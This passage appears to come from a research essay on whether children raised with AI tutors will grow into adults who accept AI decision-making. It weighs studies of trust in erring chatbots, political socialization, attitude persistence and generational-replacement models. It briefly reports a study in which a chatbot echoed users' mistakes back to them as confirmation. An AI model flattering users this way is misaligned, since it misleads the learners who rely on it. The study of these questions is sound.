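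Many of the pupils who accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers probably had no better answer to offer. The puzzles were hard, and the researchers had chosen wrong answers that looked convincing. Pupils who rejected a wrong answer then had to choose from four others, and they found the right one in only 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Following a source that might be right is sensible when the alternative is a guess, so accepting its answer does not necessarily show blind trust.

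Pupils need a tutor most when they know too little to check its answers. A team led by Tiffany Li at Stevens Institute of Technology built a statistics chatbot with planted errors and gave it to 177 college students and adult learners. Participants could consult a textbook and search the web, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems. They still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

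In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), some participants may have noticed the chatbot's errors without reporting them, but their work suggests that most did not notice them. Participants who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who did not. The study also found that undetected errors lowered learners' confidence in their own ability. A pupil could then blame herself for the chatbot's mistake and rely on the chatbot more.

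*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during quizzes and concluded that they did not over-rely on it. In 46 of the conversations, students ignored correct advice and got the question wrong, which happened more often than following incorrect advice. But ChatGPT gave correct advice in most of the conversations, so students had far fewer chances to follow incorrect advice than to ignore correct advice. A fairer test would measure how often students followed ChatGPT's advice when it was wrong.

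Learners seem to notice when a tutor makes many errors. In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners AI feedback on maths problems and varied how many errors the feedback contained. Those who saw more errors rated it as less useful. The danger is greater with a tutor that is usually right. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) suggests that undergraduates who had good early experiences with an AI system checked its later advice less carefully.

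None of these studies tested whether a pupil would accept a tutor's decision to move her to a lower maths group.

### Whether schools train children to expect machine decisions

The BERA blog post's concern about software constantly predicting and scoring children can be turned into an argument about practical authority. Suppose software chooses a girl's reading exercises at seven, predicts her exam results at eleven and flags her essays at fifteen. When a council later uses similar software to decide her housing application, she has lived with such decisions for most of her life, so she expects software to decide even if she doesn't trust it much.

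Parts of this already happen, such as placement by test score in Tennessee and real-time tracking in El Salvador. The last step, that school experience shapes what adults will accept from a government, is speculation. The tutor trials measured learning and use, not whether pupils came to see software as entitled to make decisions.

One objection is that schools accustomed children to impersonal decisions long before AI. Pupils stop work when a bell rings, and an examiner they will never meet decides whether they go to university. If this taught unquestioning obedience to whoever runs the system, earlier generations would already have learned it. AI adds something new mainly when it removes the person a pupil could complain to.

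In August 2020, after the pandemic had led the government to cancel exams, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set A-level grades, which decide university places. The model lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Pupils protested in the streets, and within a week the government went back to the teachers' grades.

Growing up around computers did not make the pupils accept grades set by one. But they knew what grades their teachers had wanted to give them, and many were about to lose a university place. A later cohort without teachers' grades for comparison would find it harder to notice an unfair result, and its school would have no other grades to use instead of the model's.

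A proper test would randomly assign schools to have either software or teachers place pupils, using the same information. After a year or two, researchers could give the pupils an unfair decision made by a different machine and see who appealed.

### Whether lessons about AI teach scepticism

Using AI in class could also weaken its authority. A teacher can point out a chatbot's mistakes to the class, as the buzzer did with the robot partner's mistakes in the guessing game. Children who only use chatbots alone don't get that help, so banning AI from lessons could leave them more credulous.

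A German teacher at the Tallinn school told Евроком that AI will just give the answer unless the teacher designs the task carefully, and that it doesn't supply good teaching methods by itself. The programme needs many teachers who understand this, but the school's educational technologist thinks a lot of them still lack the skills.

Simply warning pupils seems to do little. Puppart and Aru had half of their pupils spend about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails. These pupils accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the control group, but with so few participants this difference could easily be chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct answers, while the control group rejected 19%. The text may have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT without helping them tell when it was wrong.

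Longer, practical lessons seem to work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Of these, 76 attended a two-hour workshop where they discussed faulty chatbot answers and practised judging and improving prompts. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts secretly left out important information.

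| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Their follow-up questions doubled, which is impressive for a two-hour lesson, though their scores rose only modestly. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than individual pupils at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also excluded 27 workshop pupils who missed the test. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted longer than two days.

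Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, trained people in AI literacy and prompting, then examined how often a chatbot repeated their mistakes. After the training, the chatbot directly copied users' wrong rankings less often, but their errors still distorted its advice. A pupil who asks a chatbot to check her reasoning may likewise get her own mistake back, apparently confirmed by an independent source.

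In the French workshop, Clerc and colleagues also did not try to teach the skills that matter most for AI's authority, which are deciding when not to use AI and checking facts against outside sources. After the workshop, pupils' reported trust in AI had not clearly changed. They had become better at getting good answers from a chatbot, which is useful but could lead them to consult it more. Refusing a machine's decision takes different practice, which a school could provide by letting pupils appeal automated marks to a teacher and changing the mark when the pupil is right.

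## Whether attitudes formed in childhood last

A pupil's view of machines at 13 matters to the generational hypothesis only if she holds a similar view at 40. Nobody has yet followed people who grew up with conversational AI into mature adulthood, so the evidence here comes from other childhood influences, such as presidents, dictatorships and school textbooks.

These cases suggest that childhood opinions of a particular leader change easily. Broader outlooks last better, but many seem to settle in the late teens and early twenties, and they probably last best when adult experience keeps reinforcing them. Meeting AI at six may therefore affect lasting attitudes less than hypothesized, and continued use at 20 may affect them more.

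### Children who thought the president knew everything

American children around 1960 had a very high opinion of their president. *The Benevolent Leader* (Greenstein, 1960) drew on a survey of 659 children aged about 9 to 13 in New Haven, Connecticut, who showed little of the cynicism about politicians common among adults. In a national study from 1962, children in the third to fifth grades saw the president as "benevolent, omniscient, omnipotent", according to Time's *American Notes*. The six-year-old who told her mother that ChatGPT knows everything described a machine in much the same way.

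David Easton and Jack Dennis, in *Children in the Political System* (1969), argued that this early idealisation helps hold a political system together. Children first meet government as a person, usually the president or a policeman, and later extend their goodwill to institutions such as Congress. Robert Hess and Judith Torney's *The Development of Political Attitudes in Children*, based on the same large survey, traces a similar path from father, policeman and president to more abstract ideas. Easton called the result diffuse support, a reserve of goodwill that doesn't depend on what the government has done for someone lately. Specific support comes from benefits people think they are getting.

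A girl who likes her AI tutor because it got her through chemistry is giving it specific support, which she may withdraw if she fails physics. The hypothesis requires diffuse support, because people would have to keep accepting AI control even when they hated its decisions.

The later history of these children fits the theory poorly. Those in the second to eighth grades in 1962 were about 15 to 22 in 1970, when protests against the Vietnam War were widespread on American campuses. Their early idealisation plainly didn't make them a docile generation, although most of them never protested, and some who attacked the president may have done so out of respect for the presidency.

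Children's views could also reverse quickly. During Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency, the political scientist F. Christopher Arterton found that children of the same ages as those in the 1962 study tended to see the president as malevolent, though still powerful. According to Time, he questioned one small group, so comparing them with a national sample is rough. But the change was large, and it suggests that children get their ideas about authority from the adults and news around them.

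Children's surroundings mattered before Watergate too. *The Malevolent Leader* (Jaros, Hirsch and Fleron, 1968) found that children in a poor part of Appalachia viewed political leaders much less favourably than other American children did. A child whose parents have lost work to AI may likewise never go through a stage of admiring it.

Adults' trust in government after Watergate gives Easton and Dennis some support. Twenty-five years later, Gallup's *Americans' Faith In Government Shaken But Not Shattered By Watergate* (1997) concluded that confidence in the country's leaders had never been the same, but that the scandal's long-term effect on trust was relatively light. People can apparently lose faith in an officeholder and keep much of their faith in the system. If attitudes toward AI are similar, a scandal could ruin trust in one company's chatbot without much reducing people's general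 willingness to let machines make decisions.

Some childhood beliefs about authority disappear because people find out how things work. Greenstein (1975), in *The Benevolent Leader Revisited*, reported interviews from 1969–70 with small groups of English, French and American children. The English children were remarkably positive about the Queen, and many thought she ran the country. They directed any hostility at the prime minister. English adults know that the monarch doesn't govern, though many remain fond of the monarchy. A child who grows up with a chatbot may likewise learn that a company built it to make money and still be fond of it.

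### When attitudes settle

The idea that childhood attitudes last for life, which political scientists call the persistence hypothesis, is one of several accounts of how openness to change varies with age. The impressionable-years hypothesis holds that people are most open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and much less so afterwards. *How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026) puts the impressionable years at 18 to 25. A third account, increasing persistence, holds that people become steadily less open to change throughout their lives.

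*Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1989) tested the last two accounts using American election surveys that reinterviewed the same people between 1956 and 1960, between 1972 and 1976, and during 1980. For each age group, Krosnick and Alwin estimated how well people's attitudes at one interview predicted their attitudes at a later one, after allowing for random error in the answers. Attitudes were least stable among the youngest adults. Stability rose sharply after that and stayed high, as the impressionable-years hypothesis predicts. The increasing-persistence hypothesis predicts a gradual rise with age.

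If many political attitudes are still changing at 20, a child may later rethink what she absorbed from a chatbot at six, which weakens the strongest version of the generational hypothesis. But the surveys covered only adults' views on politics, so they don't show whether some deeper habit, such as asking a machine before asking a person, settles earlier.

Young adults' attitudes could be more changeable because they encounter more new things as they leave home, start jobs and make new friends, or because they give new information more weight. Elias Dinas tried to separate these explanations in *Opening "Openness to Change"* by studying reactions to Watergate, which people of all ages heard about at the same time. Young adults still reacted more, so the difference in exposure can't be the whole explanation.

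Suppose an AI system that assigns hospital treatment turns out in 2035 to have been harming patients. People who are 20 that year will have used chatbots since primary school. Dinas's result suggests that their views of AI would move the most, whereas the hypothesis predicts that they would be the hardest to turn against it.

People do not necessarily become steadily more rigid after their twenties. *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course* (Eaton, Visser and colleagues, 2009) starts from evidence that resistance to persuasion peaks in midlife and falls in old age. It attributes part of the peak to power, because middle-aged people more often hold positions in which others expect them to stand firm. If so, some of today's older sceptics about AI could still change their minds, and the people who grew up with AI would be most resistant to persuasion in about 30 years, when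 they are running the ministries and courts.

### What parents pass on

Generational replacement changes a society's attitudes only if children differ from the people they replace, and many children resemble their parents. *Politics Across Generations* (Jennings, Stoker and Bowers, 2001) uses unusually good data on this resemblance. Researchers interviewed American high school seniors and their parents in 1965, then surveyed the former students several more times up to 1997, when they also surveyed the students' own children.

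Children were more likely to share their parents' political views when the family often talked about politics and the parents' views stayed consistent. Young people who had taken on their parents' views also changed less in early adulthood than those who had left home without firm views.

Parents who object to AI control could therefore pass on their objections, but probably only if they voice them. Pew's survey suggested that some parents don't know their teenager uses a chatbot. Smith and Wang (2025), in a paper on party loyalty in Florida households, describe political identities as forming through daily interactions at home. For some children, those interactions now include chatbot conversations that their parents never hear.

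Parents also need to have a view before they can pass it on. American parents have generally told their children which party they support. Far fewer have told them that a person should be able to overrule a computer, because until recently there was little need to say so. If Mannheim was right about what adults bother to teach, parents will discuss this principle more as AI systems start to threaten it.

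### How often adults change their minds for good

If adults change their minds easily, childhood attitudes don't matter much, however strong they once were. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined how much adults' attitudes change in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. They used 183 questions from the General Social Survey, in which the same American adults were interviewed three times, about two years apart.

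Their test depends on what happens after someone gives a new answer. Suppose a woman says in 2006 that most people can be trusted and in 2008 that they can't. If she has really changed her mind, her answer in 2010 should look more like the one from 2008. If she has a settled view and was just in a bad mood on one of those days, her third answer is as likely to match the first as the second. Kiley and Vaisey put this into an equation:

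predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant, and β measures how predictable people's answers are overall. The important term, φ, divides the weight between the two earlier answers. If φ is 0.5, both predict the third answer equally well, as they would if views were settled. If φ is near 1, the more recent answer gets nearly all the weight, which means people's changes of mind have lasted.

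Most values fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 questions showed no sign of lasting change. On the question of whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two interviews, and 147 of them gave the new answer again at the third. Chance alone would have produced about 129. Only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, therefore seemed to have changed their minds for good. That figure did not exceed 5% on any question.

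In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the analysis with a method that made fuller use of all three answers. They counted each question in each of three overlapping panels as a separate case, for a total of 536. The settled model fitted better in 71% of cases and the updating model in 16%; the rest were unclear. Answers to questions about trust in other people were among the most settled.

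These results favour generational replacement as a way for attitudes to spread, but they are weaker evidence that attitudes form in childhood. The youngest people in the survey were 18, so a view that was settled by the first interview could have formed at age 7 or 17. On some questions, including trust in other people, lasting change appeared among people aged 30 or under but not among older people, which fits the impressionable years hypothesis. But only 22 of the 108 questions with any sign of lasting change showed a consistent difference by age, and on eight of those older people changed more.

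The first method also can't detect when everyone's attitudes shift in the same direction by the same amount, because α absorbs the shift. If the whole country became friendlier to AI in the same two years, φ might not change.

Researchers who study longer periods find more change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used 428 measures from five countries and found that adults do change in lasting ways, but these changes are small compared with the differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* reports much the same result from 609 questions, and also finds that change is less common among American college graduates than among people without a degree. Both sides agree that most adults change a little and few change a lot, so the dispute is partly about emphasis.

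The exceptions are the most useful part of this research for AI. The highest φ in Kiley and Vaisey's study was for confidence in the executive branch. In the panel that ran from 2008 to 2012, φ was 0.95. Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between that panel's first two interviews, so the same question came to refer to a different administration. In the next panel, which fell entirely within Obama's presidency, φ dropped to 0.57. Questions about gay rights, which Vaisey named as a possible exception in his later study, also showed an unusual amount of lasting change.

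The meaning of the question "Do you trust AI?" changes as AI changes. A person who answered it in 2023 was thinking of a chatbot that made elementary mistakes, and by 2040 "AI" may refer to something that no one has built yet. Trust in AI will therefore probably change a good deal during adulthood, more like confidence in the government of the day than like trust in other people. A more general belief might be much more stable, such as the belief that people affected by a decision should be able to appeal to another person. That belief is also closer to what people would have to give up under AI control.

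### Nazi schooling, Chinese textbooks and East Germany

Surveys of ordinary adults can't show what caused their settled views. Natural experiments are better for this, because an outside event changes what some people grow up with for reasons largely unrelated to their opinions.

There is evidence from Germany that early indoctrination lasts. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared the answers that Germans of different ages gave to surveys in 1996 and 2006. Committed anti-Semites, defined as people who gave extreme answers to a range of questions about Jews, were two to three times as common among those who had grown up under the Nazis as in the population as a whole. By then the regime had been gone for half a century, and West Germany had officially condemned its ideas for most of that time.

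Those cohorts also lived through war and defeat as children, so schooling may not account for the whole difference. But the effect was strongest among people from districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914, which war and defeat alone wouldn't easily explain. Nazi teaching seems to have worked best where local adults already agreed with it. It also reached children through school, the Hitler Youth, radio and film all at once, which is very unlike any child's experience of chatbots.

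Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced new school textbooks in different years, and the government had documented which political views it wanted them to encourage. Because the timing varied, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, could compare students who had used the new books with students who had used the old ones, while allowing for differences between provinces and between years. They surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. According to the economist Chris Blattman's summary of an early version, those who had studied the new curriculum trusted government officials more and were more sceptical of free markets. Evidence on whether students also behaved differently was mixed.

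So a government can shift pupils' trust in officials by changing their textbooks, even without frightening their parents. This is closer to what an AI tutor might do, especially if someone designed it for that purpose. But the participants were students at an elite university, only a few years out of school and still in their impressionable years, and some may have given the answers they thought safe. Blattman remarked that China was only fine-tuning what Americans and Europeans had done with their own schools for decades.

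East Germany shows what can happen when the system that formed people's views disappears. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, by Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private individuals should be responsible for people's financial security, for example when they are ill or out of work. After the war, the system people lived under depended mainly on which part of Germany they lived in, so a later gap in views between east and west was probably an effect of communism.

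East Germans were more in favour of state intervention than West Germans, and the gap was widest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. The gap was closing fast enough to disappear within one or two generations. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attributed about a third of the convergence to older people dying and younger ones growing up, and the rest to people changing their minds.

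Even people who had spent their whole childhood and working life under communism moved towards western views once they lived under western institutions, which is strong evidence against the idea that early experience fully determines later attitudes. The age pattern also suggests that years of exposure mattered, including those in adulthood, whereas the hypothesis about AI emphasizes childhood.

Anti-Semitism persisted long after the Nazis, whereas support for the communist welfare state was fading within 12 years of reunification. One possible reason is that East Germans dealt with the new institutions every week, and their experience kept contradicting their expectations. Most Germans after 1945 seldom or never met a Jewish person, because the Nazis had murdered or driven out most of the country's Jews, so they had little personal experience to set against what they had been taught. If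 this explanation is right, beliefs about AI should be fairly easy to correct, because people will deal with AI all the time. But the same contact would strengthen a favourable view of AI if the systems generally worked well.

### When teaching backfires

School policies can also have the opposite of their intended effect. After the First World War, several American states banned German from their schools to assimilate the children of German immigrants. In *Backlash* (2020), Vasiliki Fouka compared German Americans who were young enough to be affected by the bans with those who were not, in states with and without such laws. Those affected were more likely to marry other German Americans and give their children distinctly German names, and less likely to volunteer in the Second World War.

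The effect lasted more than 20 years, so childhood experience did matter, but the result was the opposite of what the policy's designers wanted. The bans attacked something families valued, and children presumably learned at home to resent the bans. Nazi schooling was most successful where local opinion already agreed with it.

This suggests that forcing children to use AI is a poor way to create lasting acceptance of it. South Korea's AI textbooks met opposition from parents within months, and a child whose school made her use one while her parents fought it might remember it with dislike for the rest of her life. She would have less reason to rebel against a chatbot she found herself and enjoyed. Banning companion chatbots might likewise make some teenagers more attached to them. I doubt this would happen often, because being German was an identity people shared with their parents, neighbours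 and church, and few families feel that way about an app.

### When nobody remembers the alternative

All of these cases involve attitudes that people could abandon. A baseline, by contrast, can shift without anyone being persuaded, simply because people lack experience of what came before.

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described the problem in *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995). He wrote that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. If a stock falls by 30% during each of four successive careers, about three quarters of the fish are gone, but no scientist has seen a loss greater than 30%. Pauly thought old anecdotes could help correct this. For example, a colleague's grandfather was annoyed in the 1920s that bluefin tuna got caught in his mackerel nets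 off Denmark, where a young scientist would not have expected to find any.

Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea by interviewing 108 Mexican fishers from three generations for *Rapidly Shifting Environmental Baselines among Fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005). Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young ones did. On their best days, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young ones had. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, although men who had caught them were still alive.

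The psychologist Peter Kahn found something similar in children, which he calls environmental generational amnesia. He and Batya Friedman interviewed children in a poor neighbourhood of Houston, then one of the most polluted cities in the United States. Many understood what air pollution was but didn't think Houston had any. They had never breathed cleaner air to compare with their own. Similarly, a pupil could pass an exam on the dangers of automated decisions without noticing that software had put her in the lower maths group.

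This could happen in a government office. Suppose a benefits department has 20 officials who can overrule its software when a new manager arrives, and 14 when she retires. Her successor starts with 14 and leaves 10 in place, and the next manager leaves 7. None of the managers thinks much has changed, and none needs to particularly trust the software for this to happen.

This mechanism also avoids most of the difficulties with childhood attitudes. It can work even if people's trust in AI collapses at 20 and recovers at 30, because someone who distrusts the software may still not know that an official could once overrule it. East Germans, by contrast, could always see an alternative across the border, many of them on West German television.

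The comparison with fish has weaknesses. Nobody counted the fish properly in the 1920s, whereas laws, court records and films will show how people ran governments before AI. Young people can also learn about a world they never lived in, as they learn that women once couldn't vote. But the fishers could also have learned about the past by asking their grandfathers.

A change in what people consider normal isn't always a loss. Few people who grew up with cash machines miss dealing with bank clerks, and it would be silly to call that amnesia.

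A change in what a generation considers normal can protect rights as well as erode them. People who have always been able to appeal against automated decisions will think of appeal as normal, and will probably be outraged to lose it. The pupils who protested against Ofqual's grades had grown up expecting exams and teachers to decide their results. If schools let pupils overturn automated marks, those pupils will expect to be able to overturn automated decisions as adults, whatever they come to think of AI.

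### How growing up with AI compares

The cases suggest that four things help an attitude last: exposure at the right age, continued reinforcement, intensity, and agreement among adults. Growing up with AI will probably provide the first two, but so far it has not provided enough of the other two.

| What helps attitudes last | Evidence from other cases | Childhood AI use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure at the right age | Krosnick and Alwin found attitudes least stable in early adulthood | Starts early and will probably continue into the impressionable years |
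| Intensity | Nazi teaching filled school, youth groups and the media | About an hour on days of use, with a minority much more involved |
| Agreement among adults | Nazi schooling worked best where prejudice was already common, and the German-language bans backfired | Low, since parents, schools and governments disagree |
| Continued reinforcement | East Germans' views changed after their institutions did | Probably high, since adults will meet AI at work and in public services |

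Children's use of AI could intensify quickly if talking toys or more active tutors become common, and it already varies widely. A lonely boy might talk to a companion for four hours a night, while a girl might only check her French homework with a chatbot. Any lasting effect will probably be concentrated in the heaviest users, who are too few to change a country's majority view by themselves.

Adults could also come to agree about AI, but at present a child is likely to hear one teacher praise it, another forbid it and a grandparent call it a menace. She hears no consistent view to take into adulthood. She also learns that the question is open, which the children who idealised the president in 1962 were rarely told.

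The strongest argument that acceptance of AI will last is that continued exposure reinforces it, but this also applies to people who first encountered AI as adults. A man who first used a chatbot at 50 will deal with the same automated tax office as his granddaughter, and if daily contact makes her accept its decisions, it may do the same to him. Acceptance would then spread mainly through intracohort change, and childhood would explain less of it than the generational hypothesis claims.

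## How fast generational replacement changes a population's opinion

Even if children raised with AI kept their attitudes for life, they would change a country's majority view slowly, because only a small fraction of adults die or come of age in any year. On fairly generous assumptions, acceptance of AI control would take almost 50 years to rise from a fifth of adults to half, counting from the year the first of these children turned 18. Opinion can move much faster when adults change their minds. Generational replacement is therefore unlikely to be what first leads a society to hand power to AI, but it could make the handover harder to reverse.

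### Splitting a change of opinion in two

A country's average opinion depends on how large each cohort is and what its members think:

average opinion = Σ (cohort's share of the population × cohort's average attitude)

The Σ means adding up over all cohorts. The average can change because the shares change or because the attitudes do. Firebaugh, in *Where does social change come from?*, points out that people often assume public opinion changes because opinions change, and forget that the public itself changes too. He showed how to separate the two using surveys that put the same question to new samples over the years. One way to write the split between two dates is:

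change in average = Σ (change in share × mean attitude) + Σ (mean share × change in attitude)

Each mean is the average of the values at the two dates. The first sum is generational replacement and the second is intracohort change. A cohort that was too young to count at the first date, or had died by the second, has an attitude at only one date, so it belongs entirely to the first sum. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* uses a version with a third term for the interaction between the two processes. That term was negligible in its example, American support for laws against interracial marriage.

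Change within cohorts and the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones can move opinion in opposite directions. In *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, Davis tracked Americans' answers to 42 opinion questions from the early 1970s to the late 1980s. He called shifts within cohorts "weather" and the succession of cohorts "climate". The overall trend was more liberal than conservative, but opinion within cohorts became more conservative during the 1970s.

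### A country with 62 cohorts

In a hypothetical country, every adult is between 18 and 79, and each of those 62 ages has the same number of people. Every year the oldest cohort dies and a new one turns 18. At the start, 20% of each adult cohort accepts AI control. From then on, 60% of each new cohort accepts it, and nobody changes their mind. This last assumption favors the hypothesis, because attitudes can change a lot in early adulthood.

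In the first year, the country loses a cohort with 20% acceptance and gains one with 60%:

(60 − 20) ÷ 62 ≈ 0.65 percentage points

Acceptance has to rise from 20% to 50%, which takes about 46 years. By then the newcomers make up three quarters of all adults. They need that large a share because only 60% of them favour AI control, while 80% of their elders oppose it.

If everyone, including children, also becomes one point more accepting each year, each new cohort starts a point higher than the last. Acceptance then rises by about 1.65 points a year and reaches 50 percent after about 18 years. Changes of mind contribute 18 points of the 30-point rise, and replacement contributes about 12.

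| New cohorts' acceptance at the start | Years to reach half by replacement alone | Years if everyone also shifts one point a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Never | 23 |
| 60% | 46 | 18 |
| 80% | 31 | 15 |

In the first row, the new cohort is twice as accepting of AI control as its grandparents, but replacement never produces a majority who accept it. Even if every newcomer accepted AI control, replacement alone would take 23 years to produce a majority.

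### Adding a start date and a real population

The children who are growing up with chatbots aren't adults yet. Someone who was six when ChatGPT came out will turn 18 around 2034. If that cohort is the first in which 60% accept AI authority, generational replacement alone would bring national acceptance to 50% around 2080.

The delay matters less if adults are already changing their minds. If acceptance rose by one percentage point a year in every age group from the end of 2026, it would be 28% when the first of these children turned 18 and would reach 50% around 2048. Generational replacement would account for fewer than nine points of the 30-point rise between 2026 and 2048.

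Real countries don't have equal cohorts, but the newcomers still have to become three quarters of all adults. About a quarter of American adults are now 64 or older. With that age structure, the newcomers would reach three quarters when the oldest of them were about 64, which is 46 years after they turned 18 and matches the result of the simple model.

Generational replacement takes longer in an older population. In Japan the oldest quarter of adults starts at about 71, so the same change would take around 53 years. The United States is ageing too, so 2080 is a little early. Older people also vote at higher rates, so a majority of voters would change later than a majority of adults. Replacement would be quicker in a young, fast-growing country, where each new cohort is larger than the ones before it.

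### Why one survey can't measure the gap

These calculations all rely on a gap between cohorts, but a single survey can't separate a cohort effect from an age effect, because people of the same age were also born at about the same time. The same problem applies to teenagers' trust in AI companions. If 60% of 20-year-olds and 20% of 70-year-olds accepted AI control in 2026, today's 20-year-olds might still be at 60% in 2076 if the gap is a cohort effect, or might have fallen to 20% if it is an age effect.

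Repeating the survey may still not show whether birth year explains the differences between cohorts. Suppose pollsters ask the question every year and find that each cohort's answers stay the same, and that each cohort is 0.8 points more accepting than the one born a year earlier. Birth year alone could explain these results, but they would also appear if each year of ageing made people 0.8 points warier while each year's events made everyone 0.8 points more accepting.

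Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, give the general form of the problem. For any number ν, the following set of yearly effects fits the data exactly as well as the true one:

age effect + ν, period effect − ν, cohort effect + ν

In the example, ν is −0.8. Both explanations give the same forecast if the trends continue, but different ones if AI stops improving and events no longer make people more accepting. In that case, replacement will keep raising acceptance for decades if birth year was the cause, but the average will level off almost at once if the cause was ageing and events.

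Following the same people as they grow up doesn't solve the problem either. A panel study could track the 13- and 14-year-olds who trusted AI companions more than older teenagers did. If they were warier at 25, researchers couldn't tell whether growing up had changed them or events in those years had made people of all ages warier.

The difficulty applies only to straight-line trends, and Fosse and Winship explain that surveys can identify departures from them. If acceptance rose gently from one birth year to the next and then jumped among people born from about 2016, and the jump stayed with those people as they aged, that would be good evidence that growing up with chatbots had made a difference.

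Researchers can also narrow the range of answers by making an assumption about one of the effects. In the example, anyone confident that ageing doesn't make people more accepting of AI could conclude that the cohort effect is at most 0.8 points per birth year. Surveys designed this way could provide a useful limit on how much replacement will change opinion, even without an exact figure.

### How Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage

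American opinion on same-sex marriage changed too fast for replacement to explain it. In the General Social Survey, approval rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) puts the trend at 1.76 percentage points a year, compared with a median of 0.24 for the 483 attitudes examined. In a country with 62 adult cohorts, replacement could change opinion by at most 1.6 points a year, even if everyone who died had opposed same-sex marriage and everyone who turned 18 supported it.

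The median attitude changes by 0.24 points a year. Generational replacement alone could produce that change if newcomers differed from the people they replace by only about 15 points, so it could account for many ordinary trends.

Support also rose within generations. The Society Pages reports that between 2003 and 2013 it went from 17% to 31% among Americans born from 1928 to 1945, and from 51% to 70% among those born after 1980. Support nearly doubled in the older group, which gained no new members. The younger group's increase is harder to interpret because many of its members turned 18 during the decade, so the later survey included people who were too young for the earlier one.

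Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, measured the split for a related question, whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. They chose it because the General Social Survey had asked it since 1973, long before it asked about marriage. Using a method that Firebaugh published in 1989, they estimated how much acceptance rose with each survey year and with each birth year, and then calculated:

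intracohort change = effect of one survey year × number of years between surveys

replacement = effect of one birth year × rise in the population's average birth year

Between 2002 and 2018, change within cohorts added 21 points, or 79% of the total, and generational replacement added about 8. The parts don't add up exactly because the method fits straight lines to a trend that wasn't straight. Age effects can also affect both parts, so 79% isn't an exact measure of how many people changed their minds.

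Between 1973 and 1991, by contrast, replacement raised acceptance by 4.8 points, while change within cohorts lowered it by 4.6. Overall opinion barely changed, although younger and more tolerant people were steadily replacing their elders. Attitudes to AI control could likewise hold steady for years if adults became warier while replacement was raising acceptance.

The share of Americans calling gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993. Generational replacement alone could not have caused this, because only about 3% of adults are replaced by new ones in two years. Rosenfeld links the fall to Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign, in which he promised to support gay rights, and to the growing number of gay people who came out to friends and relatives. In a 2013 poll cited by The Society Pages, about a third of those who had changed their minds said it was because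 they knew someone gay.

Political leaders could shift opinion on AI just as abruptly. The effect of personal contact is harder to predict, because people who deal with an AI system every day might become comfortable with it or notice how often it goes wrong.

People can also change their minds back. In Gallup (2026), support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to a peak of 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell six points to 65% by May 2026. According to Fortune (2026), most of the fall was among Republicans. Replacement alone should have raised support by a little over one point in those three years, because 78% of Americans aged 18 to 34 are in favour, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but support fell in every poll after 2023.

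If acceptance of AI control spread by persuasion, a similar reversal would be possible, at least while people still had the power to act on it.

### Decades of replacement against current AI forecasts

Some forecasters expect AI to automate most programming between about 2028 and 2030. In 2030, the children who were six when ChatGPT came out will be about 14, so they will not yet have begun to replace older voters.

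Forecasts of slower AI progress leave more time for generational replacement, but still not enough. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in spring 2026, and their median date for general AI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey defined general AI as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. By 2050, the children who grew up with chatbots would make up about a quarter of adults. In the country with 62 cohorts, replacement alone would have raised acceptance from 20% to about 30% by then.

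If these forecasts are roughly right, societies will have to decide how much power to give AI while most voters still remember life without it. Generational replacement would have plenty of time to change opinion only if powerful AI arrived much later than most experts expect, or if people kept control of it for decades after it arrived.

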